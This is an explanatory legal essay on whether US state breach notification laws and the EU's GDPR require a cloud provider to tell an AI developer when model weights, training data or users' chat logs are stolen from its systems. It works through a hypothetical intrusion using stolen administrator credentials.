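# Data breach notification laws and the theft of AI model weights from cloud providers

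## What breach notification laws do, and what a cloud provider stores for an AI developer

A data breach notification law requires an organization to tell others when an outsider has obtained certain information it holds. Most of these laws cover personal information, such as Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records, and require the organization to notify the people it concerns. California passed the first such American law in 2002. Every US state now has one, and the European Union has applied a similar duty since 2018.

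Many AI developers rent computing and storage from a cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, to train and run their models. The provider's machines then hold the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If intruders get into the provider's own systems, the provider may know long before the developer does, and the developer may never find out on its own. Whether the law would require the provider to tell the developer depends on rules that legislators wrote without model weights in mind.

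### A remedy for identity theft

The first American breach notification law followed a break-in at a facility that hosted data for which another body was responsible. On 5 April 2002 an intruder broke into a database at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, a California state computing facility. The database held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll details of about 265,000 state employees. IT World Canada reported at the time that the state controller's office discovered the break-in on 7 May, and that the controller's staff held the data center "solely responsible" for it. Employees learned of it only in late May. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Identity Theft Precautions for California State Employees* (2002), data center officials thought that nobody had removed any data but were not entirely certain.

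Joseph Simitian, then a first-term member of the State Assembly, already had a privacy bill under way. He recalled adding a duty to give notice of breaches almost as an afterthought, within two days of the filing deadline, at the suggestion of the lawyer Deirdre Mulligan, in a talk that opens the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). The bill passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum needed. Then all 120 legislators received the form letter telling them they were among the Teale victims. Simitian and a senior senator, Steve Peace, moved the notice duty into a pair of identical bills, which passed quickly.

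Peace's bill was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), which took effect on 1 July 2003. Its opening findings are almost entirely about identity theft. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, 108 percent more than the year before, and victims needed to know quickly so that they could limit the damage. The rest of the statute follows from that reasoning. It covers a person's name in combination with an identifier that a thief could use, such as a Social Security number, and excludes data that the company had encrypted. A short clause also requires companies that hold someone else's data to notify the owner. This clause is the earliest American form of notice to the customer, meaning the message a provider sends to the company whose data it stores, as distinct from notice to individuals or to a regulator. But it applies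 only to the same short list of data as the rest of the statute.

Other states copied California. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law, and by 2018 all fifty did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Its notification duty covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, a much wider class than the American lists. Like the state laws, it exists to protect the people the data describe.

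Has notice reduced identity theft? Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, exploited the fact that states adopted their laws at different times. They took the identity theft reports that consumers filed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009 and added them up by state and half-year, which gave 800 observations. In simplified form they then fitted the equation

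identity theft(s, t) = β₀ + β₁ · law(s, t) + controls(s, t) + θ(s) + λ(t) + error

where law(s, t) is 1 if state s had a breach law in force in period t and 0 if it had none. The term θ(s) absorbs lasting differences between states, and λ(t) absorbs swings that hit the whole country at once. The controls include income, unemployment, population, other credit laws and reports of other kinds of fraud. What remains, β₁, is the change that goes with having the law. They found that adoption cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

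The effect is modest, and the data behind it are rough. The FTC figures come from victims' own reports and do not separate thefts that began with a corporate breach from those that began with a stolen wallet. Romanosky and colleagues had to argue that the laws could affect only thefts that began with a breach, and that the other thefts therefore added noise to the estimate without biasing it.

A later study, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024), found similar results by comparing each adopting state with a weighted blend of other states chosen to resemble it. Basic notice duties lowered identity theft reports by about 3 to 5 percent. Rules that also required notice to a state regulator lowered them by about 10 percent, as did rules that extended the duty to encrypted data. Requiring companies to report breaches they judged to be low-risk seemed to raise identity theft reports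 by about 5 percent. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler) found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws.

Together, these results suggest that notice works mainly by letting people protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit or closing an account, and much less by pushing companies to tighten their security. None of these studies measures the loss to a company whose trade secrets have been stolen. The lawyer Michael Gold argues in *A new day has dawned* (2026) that the usual statutes may not apply when someone extracts model weights, because no individual's Social Security number or bank details have been exposed.

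### What the provider holds

A model's weights are "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", according to OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. They are valuable because the numbers are expensive to find. The research organization RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model processes).

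Training also leaves behind other files, called training artifacts, which include datasets, code, settings, logs, records of human feedback, and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights that the developer saves partway through training so that a run can resume after a crash. A long run can leave dozens of them, and a late one may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. A thief who copies the training code gets part of the developer's know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that this know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while a developer can gather its weights on a few guarded servers. For breach laws, the more important difference is that some artifacts, such as chat logs and feedback records, plainly contain information about people, while a settings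 file normally does not.

On rented infrastructure, these files exist in several places. The main copies are in the provider's storage, usually encrypted. Other copies are on backups and duplicate disks elsewhere, which people forget about. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that an insecure backup can undo the protection around a running model. The machines must also decrypt the weights into the processors' memory each time the developer uses the model, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow at this scale. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, an ordinary infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

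Confidential computing is a technical answer to this. Special hardware walls off part of the memory, even from the host machine's operating system, and produces a signed proof of which code is running inside. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the method should keep out anyone with privileged access to the host, the storage, the network, the data center or the support tools. The document also lists threats the method does not stop, including flawed software inside the protected memory and an intruder who has taken over the administrator responsible for releasing the keys. A developer that has not set up such a system is trusting the provider's staff and is also exposed to anyone who steals their credentials.

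This layering also explains why the two companies see different things. The developer watches its own account and the virtual machines it rents. Beneath these is the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, someone can shut services down, duplicate them or change their security settings. Suppose an intruder uses a provider administrator's password to duplicate a disk from there. The developer would see no strange login or unfamiliar process inside its virtual machine. Any trace would be in the provider's logs, which the developer cannot read unless the provider shares them. If the intruder had instead stolen a password from one of the developer's own engineers, the developer would probably have the better view, and at Teale the controller's office noticed the breach. Thefts that only the provider knows about are harder for the law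 to address.

### Four questions and a worked example

Lawyers call the combination of data and event that brings a duty to notify into play its trigger. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) compares the statutes of the fifty states and the District of Columbia by means of 50 questions, several of them about companies that process data for others. For a cloud provider and an AI developer, four questions decide most of it:

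1. Is the data covered? A law may list particular identifiers, cover everything about a person, or name a type of system or a type of secret.
2. Is the event covered? Some laws require that an outsider acquired the data, and for others access is enough. Many contain an encryption exception, under which no notice is due if the data taken were encrypted and the key was not taken.
3. Who must tell whom? A duty to write to individuals or to a regulator does not by itself put anything in the developer's hands. The duty that matters most here is notice to the customer.
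4. By when? The clock may start at the intrusion, at its discovery, or only once the provider has concluded that a breach took place.

An invented case shows how much can depend on each answer. An AI developer rents storage from a cloud provider and keeps four things there: a finished model's weights, the text used to train it, the training code, and users' chat logs, including their names and e-mail addresses. The model has 500 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 2 bytes each, they fill 1 terabyte. The provider encrypts all of these files and manages the keys.

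An intruder obtains the provider's administrator credentials and holds them for nine days before the provider notices and cancels them. The provider's engineers can establish from the logs that the credentials gave access to the storage holding the developer's files, but not whether the intruder copied anything. The developer has seen nothing unusual.

Nine days is plenty of time to copy a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second can move that much in a little over two hours. An intruder trying to avoid notice could spread the copying over all nine days at about 10 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to spot, but size helps much less against an intruder who copies slowly. In this case, the provider also has no record of outgoing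 traffic that would show whether the model was copied.

The provider holds the encryption keys, so the encryption may not have protected the files. If the stolen credentials let the intruder use those keys, or request files that the storage system decrypts on request, the encryption gave no protection. If a separate system guarded the keys and the credentials did not give access to it, the intruder may have taken a terabyte of unreadable data. Only the provider can find out which happened, and its lawyers will want to know before they decide whether it must notify anyone.

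## US state laws: when a company storing another's data must report a breach

In the worked example, the provider's lawyers would probably start with California. The current version of its 2002 law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, places one duty to give notice on a company that owns or licenses the data and another, in subdivision (b), on a company that only stores it.

### Two duties in the California statute

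A data owner that does business in California must tell residents when an unauthorized person has acquired their personal information, or when the owner reasonably believes this has happened. Until the end of 2025, it had to do so "in the most expedient time possible", according to the older text of the statute on FindLaw. Senate Bill 446 (SB 446), which took effect on 1 January 2026, replaced that phrase with a limit of 30 calendar days from discovery of the breach. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which supported the bill, found that only about 10 percent of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day limit. That figure may be too low, since the group seems to have counted from the date of the breach rather than from its discovery.

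The owner can take longer than 30 days if the police need the delay, or if it needs the time to find out how far the breach extended and secure its systems again. An owner that writes to more than 500 residents must also send a sample of the letter to the state's attorney general within 15 days.

In the current text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, subdivision (b) is the part that matters for an AI developer. It requires a business that maintains personal information it does not own to notify the owner or licensee "immediately following discovery" of a breach. The duty again applies if an unauthorized person acquired the information, or if the business reasonably believes so. SB 446 left this duty essentially unchanged, and the legislature has never defined "immediately" in hours or days.

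The permission to delay notice while investigating applies only to the owner's letters to residents. A provider may delay its notice only if a law enforcement agency determines that it would impede a criminal investigation. The provider therefore legally has less time than the developer. In practice, the provider takes its time before the duty begins, because the duty starts only when it discovers a breach, and its own staff decide when a suspicious login has become one.

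Any delay at that stage does not shorten the developer's own deadline, since its 30 days start when the provider's notice arrives, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025). If the provider takes two months to reach a conclusion, the developer's users may not hear until the third month. However, the provider cannot escape the duty by contract, since Mintz's *California*, a law firm's summary, notes that any waiver of the statute is void.

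### The list of data elements

Personal information in section 1798.82 takes two forms. The main one is a person's last name, with a first name or initial, combined with at least one of these:

- a Social Security number
- a driver's license, state identity card, tax, passport or military number, or a similar number from a government document
- a bank account or card number, with whatever code or password opens the account
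- medical information
- health insurance information
- biometric data used to confirm identity, such as a fingerprint
- data from automated license plate readers
- genetic data

The other form is a username or email address together with either a password or a security question and answer that would open an online account.

Only the listed items count. A name with a home address does not qualify, nor does a name with years of private correspondence, unless the correspondence contains a listed item. The statute also excludes publicly available information, but only what governments have lawfully released from their records. A person's diagnosis is therefore not excluded merely because it appears on a website.

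The lists vary between states. At the start of 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 24 of the 51 jurisdictions it surveyed as explicitly covering medical information and 22 as covering biometric data explicitly. *Commentary on Proposed Model Data Breach Notification Law* (2024), from the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, criticizes such definitions as static. Nobody can interpret them to include a category that the legislature left out, so each legislature has to amend its list when a new kind of data becomes worth stealing.

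### Acquisition, access and stolen keys

California defines a breach as the unauthorized "acquisition" of data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information, but it does not define acquisition. New York's law, published by the State Senate as *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025), lists signs of acquisition that a company may consider: someone has downloaded or copied the information, has physical possession of a device containing it, or has used it, for instance to open fraudulent accounts.

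New York's law also applies when an intruder accessed the information without acquiring it. The law lists separate signs of access, including indications that an unauthorized person viewed, used or altered the information, or communicated with it. Most states still require acquisition. The Sedona Conference names Florida, New Jersey, Connecticut and Rhode Island among the minority where access is enough, and notes that New York has joined them.

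The difference between access and acquisition matters more in a cloud than it did when thieves carried off computers, because an intruder can read files on a provider's machines, and do harm with what they contain, without copying them. The Sedona Conference raises a second objection to the acquisition standard: it rewards poor record-keeping. A company with detailed logs may be able to prove that someone copied its files, and so have to send notices, while a company with few logs can say it has no evidence of copying. The "reasonable belief" test is meant to close this gap, but the states that rely on it give no examples of what makes a belief reasonable.

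In California, an owner must give notice about encrypted information only if the intruder also acquired the encryption key or "security credential" and the owner reasonably believes that it could make the information readable. A security credential can be a key or a confidential process for making data readable, so an administrator's login that makes the storage system return decrypted files arguably qualifies.

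The rule on stolen keys is part of the owner's duty, but subdivision (b), which governs a provider's notice to its customer, has no such rule. The main definition of personal information also covers only cases where the name or the listed element is unencrypted. A provider's lawyer could therefore argue that encrypted files never trigger subdivision (b), even if the intruder has the key. A court would probably reject this argument, because the owner could then have to notify residents of a theft that nobody had to tell it about. The rule also depends on the owner's belief about the key, and if the provider manages the key, a developer cannot have any belief about its theft until the provider reports it.

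New York's wording is better suited to cloud storage because it covers encrypted information if someone has "accessed or acquired" the key. An intruder in a cloud can often use a key without holding a copy, and "accessed" fits that case better than "acquired" does.

The encryption exception may not apply at all if the storage system decrypted the files for the intruder. The Sedona Conference points out that data encrypted on a disk will at some point be available in unencrypted form, and that taking it then is a breach. On that view, it hardly matters where the key was.

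### How New York, Florida and Texas differ

New York, Florida and Texas require a company that stores someone else's data to notify the owner or customer of a breach. The table below compares their rules with California's.

| State | Event that counts | When the storing company must tell its customer | If the data were encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Acquisition | Immediately after discovery | Notice to residents if the intruder also acquired the key; no matching words in the provider's duty |
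| New York | Access or acquisition | Immediately, and within 30 days of discovery | Counts if someone accessed or acquired the key |
| Florida | Access | As soon as practicable, and within 10 days of determining that a breach occurred or having reason to believe so | Excluded; no express rule on stolen keys |
| Texas | Acquisition | Immediately after discovery | Counts if the intruder has the key |

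Florida gives the developer the strongest position. Public.Law's *Security of confidential personal information* reproduces the statute, which defines a "third-party agent" as a company under contract to maintain, store or process personal information for another. This includes a cloud provider whose customer stores such information. The agent's ten days to notify the customer can start before it has confirmed a breach, because reason to believe that one occurred is enough. The agent must also give the customer all the information it needs to send its own notices. Florida's list of data elements is slightly longer than most because it includes a name combined with any information about the person's geolocation.

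In the worked example, the provider noticed the intruder on day 9 of the intrusion. If it had reason to believe that day that a breach had occurred, Florida's limit would expire on day 19 and New York's on day 39. California and Texas require this notice immediately but set no outer limit.

Most of the deadlines that states have added in recent years are for notifying individuals, and they don't determine how soon a developer will hear from its provider. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found such deadlines in 20 jurisdictions, of which five allow 30 days, ten allow 45 and five allow 60. The law firm Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* also lists Maine as a 30-day state, so the true total may be 21.

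The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* covers any information that identifies an individual and relates to that person's physical or mental health, health care, or payment for health care. The information doesn't have to include a name combined with a listed element. New York's law can also apply without a name, provided that another identifier points to the person and is accompanied by a listed element, such as medical information.

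States also differ on whether a company must give notice when harm is unlikely. California has no such threshold, according to DWT's *California*, another law firm summary. Florida does not require a company to notify individuals if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that identity theft or other financial harm is unlikely. The company must keep that conclusion in writing for five years and send it to the state. The exception covers only notice to individuals, so the provider must still tell its customer.

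Kentucky goes further by including harm in its definition of a breach. According to the text The Sedona Conference quotes, the incident must have caused identity theft or fraud against a Kentucky resident, or the company must reasonably believe that it has or will. This narrows any duty that depends on a "breach" having occurred. An intruder who came to steal a model may have no interest in identity theft or fraud, so a provider could argue that no breach occurred, even though this is the kind of intruder the developer would most want to know about.

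The penalties are small compared with the value of a large model. In New York, a court can penalize a knowing or reckless violation with the greater of $5,000 or up to $20 per failed notification, with the total per-notification amount capped at $250,000. A provider that failed to notify only one developer would therefore face a $5,000 penalty. If the attorney general sues, the court can also award damages for the losses of a person who was entitled to notice and did not get it. A developer might qualify, but only if the breach involved personal information that entitled the developer to notice.

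Texas allows penalties of $2,000 to $50,000 per violation. Florida's larger penalties, up to $500,000, apply to companies that fail to notify the state or individuals. If an agent fails to tell its customer about a breach, Florida's Department of Legal Affairs can bring a case against it for an unfair or deceptive trade practice, but the developer cannot sue under the statute.

### The four items in the worked example

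The developer in the example stores a finished model's weights, its training text, its training code and its users' chat logs. Under the lists as written, a theft of the weights alone would not trigger a duty to report in any of these four states. This supports the lawyer Michael Gold's argument that the usual statutes may not cover stolen weights. The closest match on any of the lists is genetic data, which in California includes information derived or inferred from the analysis of a person's biological sample. The weights of a model trained on human genomes might conceivably qualify, but the statute would apply only if each person's name accompanied the data. AB 1008 amended California's consumer privacy act to recognize that AI systems can contain personal information, but it did not change the list in section 1798.82.

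Legislators have had chances to add trade secrets or models to these laws. Florida's statute mentions trade secrets, but only to require the state to keep them out of the public record if a company's report contains them. It does not require anyone to give notice when a trade secret is lost. California passed SB 53, which covers model weights, in the same year as SB 446, but did not connect the two. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 446* (2025), still describes the purpose of breach notification as helping consumers protect themselves against identity theft.

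Training code contains the kinds of personal information listed in state laws only by accident. Engineers sometimes leave working usernames and passwords in code, and a person's login to an online account would qualify in California, New York and Florida, but not in Texas. Once a developer removes these logins, nothing left in the code could trigger notice.

If the developer gathered its training text from the web, the text may well include named people discussing their illnesses, or a leaked document with identity numbers in it. Such passages can still count as personal information, because the exclusion for public information is limited to government records. But subdivision (b) requires notice to the "owner or licensee of the information", and it is not obvious that a developer owns or licenses text it copied from other people's websites. A court would probably treat the developer as the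 owner for this purpose, since nobody else could act on the notice. Florida's law avoids the problem by requiring the agent to notify the company for which it stores the data.

Chat logs seem the most likely data to trigger a reporting duty, but whether they do depends on what users typed. A file containing only names, e-mail addresses and harmless conversation would match none of the four lists, because an e-mail address counts only together with the means of opening an account. But people also describe symptoms to chatbots, ask about their medication and paste in letters from insurers. California defines medical information as information about a person's medical history, condition, treatment or diagnosis "by a health care professional". Those last words most naturally limit only treatment and diagnosis. On that reading, a named user's own description of their depression is medical information.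 In Florida, a user's remark about their current location might be enough.

Among a large number of users, some will almost certainly have written something of this kind. The provider does not know this, because it stores the logs as encrypted files and has no ordinary reason to open them. The Sedona Conference observes that finding out whether stolen files contain listed information can mean going through terabytes by hand. It would be easier for the provider to ask the developer what the files contain, but asking would reveal the breach. A provider that preferred to keep quiet could say that it had no reason to believe the logs contained anything on the list.

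If they do, a provider in California or Texas has to decide, without any record of copying, whether it reasonably believes that someone acquired the logs. Its lawyers would say that being able to reach a file is not the same as taking it. A regulator could reply that the intruder had administrator credentials for nine days, that copying the files would have taken only hours, and that people who steal such credentials usually have a purpose. Neither state's statute settles the argument, and the missing traffic records help the provider.

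New York's access standard makes notice more likely but does not guarantee it. An intruder's ability to reach stored data does not by itself show that the intruder viewed or used it, but the state's list of signs of access is open-ended, and a record of opened files would probably be enough. Florida does not define access. The Sedona Conference cites a federal decision under a different statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in which sending e-mail through a company's computers counted as accessing them. If a Florida court read "access" that broadly, entering the storage system would satisfy much of the definition of a breach. A cautious provider with customers in every state would probably follow Florida's rule, since the people whose information appears in the logs may live anywhere.

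A notice about chat logs would not have to mention the weights. California requires a breach notice to include details such as the types of personal information involved, the dates and a general description of the incident. Florida requires the company storing the data to give its customer the information needed for the customer's own notices, which also concern personal information. Still, a competent developer that learned of an intruder in its storage would immediately ask what else the intruder could have reached. The developer might therefore learn of a stolen model indirectly through these laws, because the model was stored beside personal information.

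Good security practice makes it less likely that a theft of model weights would trigger these statutes. The Sedona Conference advises companies to separate personal information from their other data so that fewer incidents require notice. A careful AI developer would also keep its weights in an isolated account with very few users. If an intruder entered only that account, the statutes would not require the provider to report the theft.

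### Proposals for change

Recent bills mostly concern notices to consumers and who pays for them. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *Proposed State Laws for Breach Notification Could Reshape Incident Response Plans* (2026), proposals in Connecticut, Hawaii and Oklahoma had died by May 2026, while bills in New Jersey and New York were still pending. New York's would require a company that was the source of a breach to offer affected people at least 12 months of identity theft services. New Jersey's Assembly Bill 1852 would require a company that maintains records for another to reimburse that other company for the cost of notices and credit reports, which could give a cloud provider another reason to hesitate before concluding that a breach had occurred.

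The Sedona Conference proposes a more thorough rewriting in its model law of August 2024. Access would replace acquisition as the trigger everywhere, and "access" would include viewing, disclosure, acquisition and exfiltration (removing data from a system). A company would have to act if a reasonable company would believe from the circumstances that access had occurred. This would weaken a provider's argument that it cannot prove copying, although there would still have to be some reason to think that the intruder had at least viewed the data. Encrypted data would remain exempt if the intruder probably did not obtain the key.

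The model law would also replace the closed list with a broad definition of personally identifiable information, covering anything about or traceable to an identifiable individual. It sorts this information into two categories. The more sensitive category resembles the present state lists and includes a name combined with an identifier, a login or a serious diagnosis. Companies would have to give notice of a breach of this data unless harm was unlikely. The wider category includes browsing history, political beliefs, details of a person's sex life and ordinary health information. For this data, companies would have to give notice only if they found harm likely. Harm means physical injury, financial loss or serious and prolonged emotional injury.

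The chat logs would plainly fall within this definition, even without a password or a Social Security number. A user whose private confessions were exposed to a stranger could well suffer the kind of distress the model law recognizes. The weights would still not be covered unless somebody could trace them to an identifiable person. The developer's commercial loss would not count as harm, because the test concerns harm to the people the information describes.

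For a developer, the proposal is in one respect worse than the present law, because it contains no separate duty to notify the data's owner. It treats any organization that possesses personally identifiable information as a "PII Controller", including a company that merely stores it, and requires that organization to ensure that the affected individuals receive notice within 60 days. The commentary leaves the companies to settle by contract which of them writes to the individuals. A cloud provider would often need the developer's help to find the addresses of the developer's users, and the developer would then learn of the breach. But if the provider could take the addresses from the logs itself, it could comply by writing to the users and the regulator, and the developer might hear of the breach from its own customers.

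## The GDPR: when a processor must report a breach to its customer

Instead of listing identifiers, the GDPR applies its breach rules to all personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable living person. Like California's statute, it places one duty on the company responsible for the data, which it calls the controller, and another on a company that handles the data for the controller, which it calls the processor. The controller decides why and how to use the data. In the worked example, the AI developer is the controller of its users' chat logs, and the cloud provider is probably its processor.

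### From the provider to the people affected

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. Unauthorized access is enough, as in New York and Florida, so a provider cannot wait for proof that someone copied the files before reporting. The definition has no harm threshold or encryption exception.

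Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of such a breach. Under Article 33(1), the controller must then report the breach to a national data protection authority, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is likely to be high.

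Encryption matters only at these later steps, when the processor should already have told the controller about the breach. The controller may decide that a breach of well-encrypted data puts nobody at risk, and Article 34 excuses it from notifying individuals if the intruder could not read what was taken.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, interprets these articles in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). Under the guidelines, the processor only has to establish that a breach occurred before it notifies the controller, and does not have to assess the risk. The controller does that, and its 72 hours normally start when the processor's message arrives.

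For an AI developer, this is the most useful feature of the European rules. Unlike in Kentucky, a provider that knows of an intrusion into personal data cannot withhold it from the developer just because it looks harmless.

The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for the provider to notify its customer. The EDPB recommends that the provider notify promptly and send further details as it learns them, and suggests that the contract require early notice. If one incident affects many customers, the provider must report to each of them. This could discourage a large provider from concluding quickly that a breach has occurred, since one set of stolen administrator credentials may give access to the storage of thousands of companies.

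A processor that fails to report a breach to its customer on time can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to controllers. For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion, 2 percent would be €2 billion, far more than the penalties in the state laws. A European authority would be unlikely to impose a fine near the maximum for one late message, but a provider can't dismiss the risk.

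The duty, however, covers only personal data breaches, which the EDPB treats as one type of security incident. The theft of a file that contains no personal data falls outside that type, so the GDPR does not require anyone to report it, however valuable the file.

### When a provider becomes aware

The provider's duty to notify its customer starts when it becomes aware of a breach, so how long it can stay silent depends on what "aware" means. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It gives no separate test for processors, but there is no obvious reason to apply a more lenient one to the company closest to the intrusion.

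Before that point, a company may carry out a short investigation, during which it does not yet count as aware. The investigation must begin as soon as possible, and in most cases the Board expects it to finish soon after the first alert. A company that delays may be treated as having failed to notify if a breach did occur. In one of the Board's examples, which is close to the cloud case, a company detects a possible intrusion into its network and checks whether the intruder compromised personal data on the system. Once the company confirms that this happened, it is clearly aware.

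The guidelines' nearest example to an inconclusive check is a lost USB key holding unencrypted data. The company often cannot find out whether anyone read the key, but it must report the loss anyway, because it is reasonably certain that it has lost the data, and loss is itself a breach. This reasoning does not help the developer when an intruder copies files from a cloud, because the originals stay in place and the provider has lost nothing. Whether a breach took place then depends on whether there was unauthorized access or disclosure.

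A provider with inconclusive logs could therefore honestly say that it suspects a breach but is not reasonably certain of one. Article 33(2) does not require it to report a suspicion to its customer. This is the weakest point in the European duty, and it resembles the weakness in California's "reasonable belief" test.

Poor records are less of an advantage in Europe, though. The GDPR requires controllers and processors to take appropriate security measures, and the EDPB treats the ability to detect and report a breach promptly as an essential part of them. A provider that cannot reconstruct nine days of activity by an intruder with administrator rights may have broken this security rule, which is separate from the duty to report a breach. The authority could then penalize the provider for its poor records even without proof that the provider was aware of a breach. But such a penalty, which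 might come years later, would not give the developer the prompt warning it needs.

### Providers that do not know what they store

A company that rents out raw storage and computing power may not know what its customers keep there. It could argue that it only supplies equipment, as a landlord supplies a warehouse, and does not process personal data.

The GDPR's definitions suggest that a cloud provider can be a processor without knowing that the data it stores are personal. Article 4(2) counts storage as processing. Article 4(8) defines a processor as anyone who processes personal data on behalf of a controller, and does not require the processor to know what the data are. The Board's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors give a closely similar example, in which a hosting company stores encrypted data for an employer without establishing whether they are personal data, and does nothing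 else with them. The Board concludes that the hosting company is a processor.

The landlord argument would be stronger for a company that rents out only floor space and electricity to customers who bring their own locked machines. In ordinary cloud storage, the provider's systems also write the files, copy them, move them between disks and, in the worked example, encrypt and decrypt them.

Article 33(2) probably applies even to personal data that the provider cannot read. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of direct identifiers are not personal data "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). If only the customer has the encryption keys, the provider could therefore argue that the files are not personal data in its hands, because it cannot identify anyone in them. But the provider acts for the developer, to whom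 the data are certainly personal, and its notice is meant to let the developer protect the people concerned. In any case, the provider in the worked example manages the keys and could read the logs.

A provider can also be a controller for some of the data on its systems, such as billing contacts, usage measurements and security logs that it keeps for its own purposes. The EDPB's *2022 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2023), which pooled investigations by 22 authorities into public bodies' use of cloud services, advises customers to settle each party's role clearly and to identify any processing the provider does as a controller. If an intruder reaches only the provider's own records, Article 33(2) does not apply. The provider would report the breach to an authority if it posed a risk to individuals, and to those individuals if the risk was high, but it might not notify the developer as a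 company.

In practice, the provider also cannot tell from the outside whether a stolen file held personal data. But Article 28(3) requires the contract between controller and processor to set out the type of personal data and the categories of people they concern, so a provider with a proper contract knows in general terms what to expect. It can settle the question by telling the customer, who knows what the files contain. The provider is supposed to do this anyway if any of the files hold personal data, and it breaks no rule by notifying a customer whose files turn out to contain none.

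### When the GDPR applies to American companies

Article 3 gives two main routes by which the GDPR can apply to a developer and a provider that are both American.

The GDPR covers the processing of personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as a subsidiary or a staffed office, even if the machines are elsewhere. It also covers a company with no EU establishment when the company handles the personal data of people in the EU in order to offer them goods or services, free or paid, or to monitor their behavior there.

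A US developer that offers its chatbot to people in France and Germany is therefore subject to the GDPR for those users' chat logs. Its cloud provider is too, since storing the logs is part of offering the service. A developer that serves only Americans and stores its data in Virginia would normally be outside the GDPR, even if a European happens to find its website.

It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to the training text. Collecting web pages that mention Europeans does not offer them a service, so for a developer without a European office, the answer would depend on whether the collection amounts to monitoring or is closely enough connected with a service the developer offers in Europe.

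The GDPR can also apply to only one of the two companies. Suppose a developer with only American users rents storage from the Irish subsidiary of a cloud provider. The subsidiary processes data in the context of its own activities in the EU, so it has a processor's duties, including the duty to notify the developer of a breach, even though the GDPR does not otherwise cover the developer. Where a developer stores its logs may therefore affect whether the provider has to tell it about an intrusion.

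Developers without an establishment in the EU have more reporting to do once a provider tells them of a breach. A company based in the EU can usually report to one lead authority. In 2022 the EDPB proposed that companies without an EU establishment report to the authority of every member state where affected people live. DigitalOcean (2022), an American cloud provider, objected that this would burden small companies without helping anyone, particularly because the authorities use different forms. The EDPB adopted the change in March 2023. A US developer with users all over Europe could have to notify authorities in 27 member states within three days of the provider's message, which makes an early and detailed message more valuable.

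### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend several digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Rijo, controllers would have to report a breach to an authority only if it was likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They would report through a single EU reporting point, shared with other regimes such as NIS2, a cybersecurity directive under which companies report incidents mainly to authorities.

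The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the higher threshold and the longer deadline. They thought these would reduce paperwork without compromising data protection, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. Several governments disliked the single reporting point, which the EU's cybersecurity agency would have run. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* describes their concerns about its complexity and the security of putting so many reports in one place.

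The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position kept the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline but replaced the EU reporting point with one in each country, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains.

| | Law in force | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the controller must report to an authority | Unless a risk is unlikely | If a high risk is likely | If a high risk is likely |
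| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Where it reports | National data protection authority | Single EU reporting point | National reporting point |
| Processor's notice to the controller | Without undue delay | No change | No change in the June draft |

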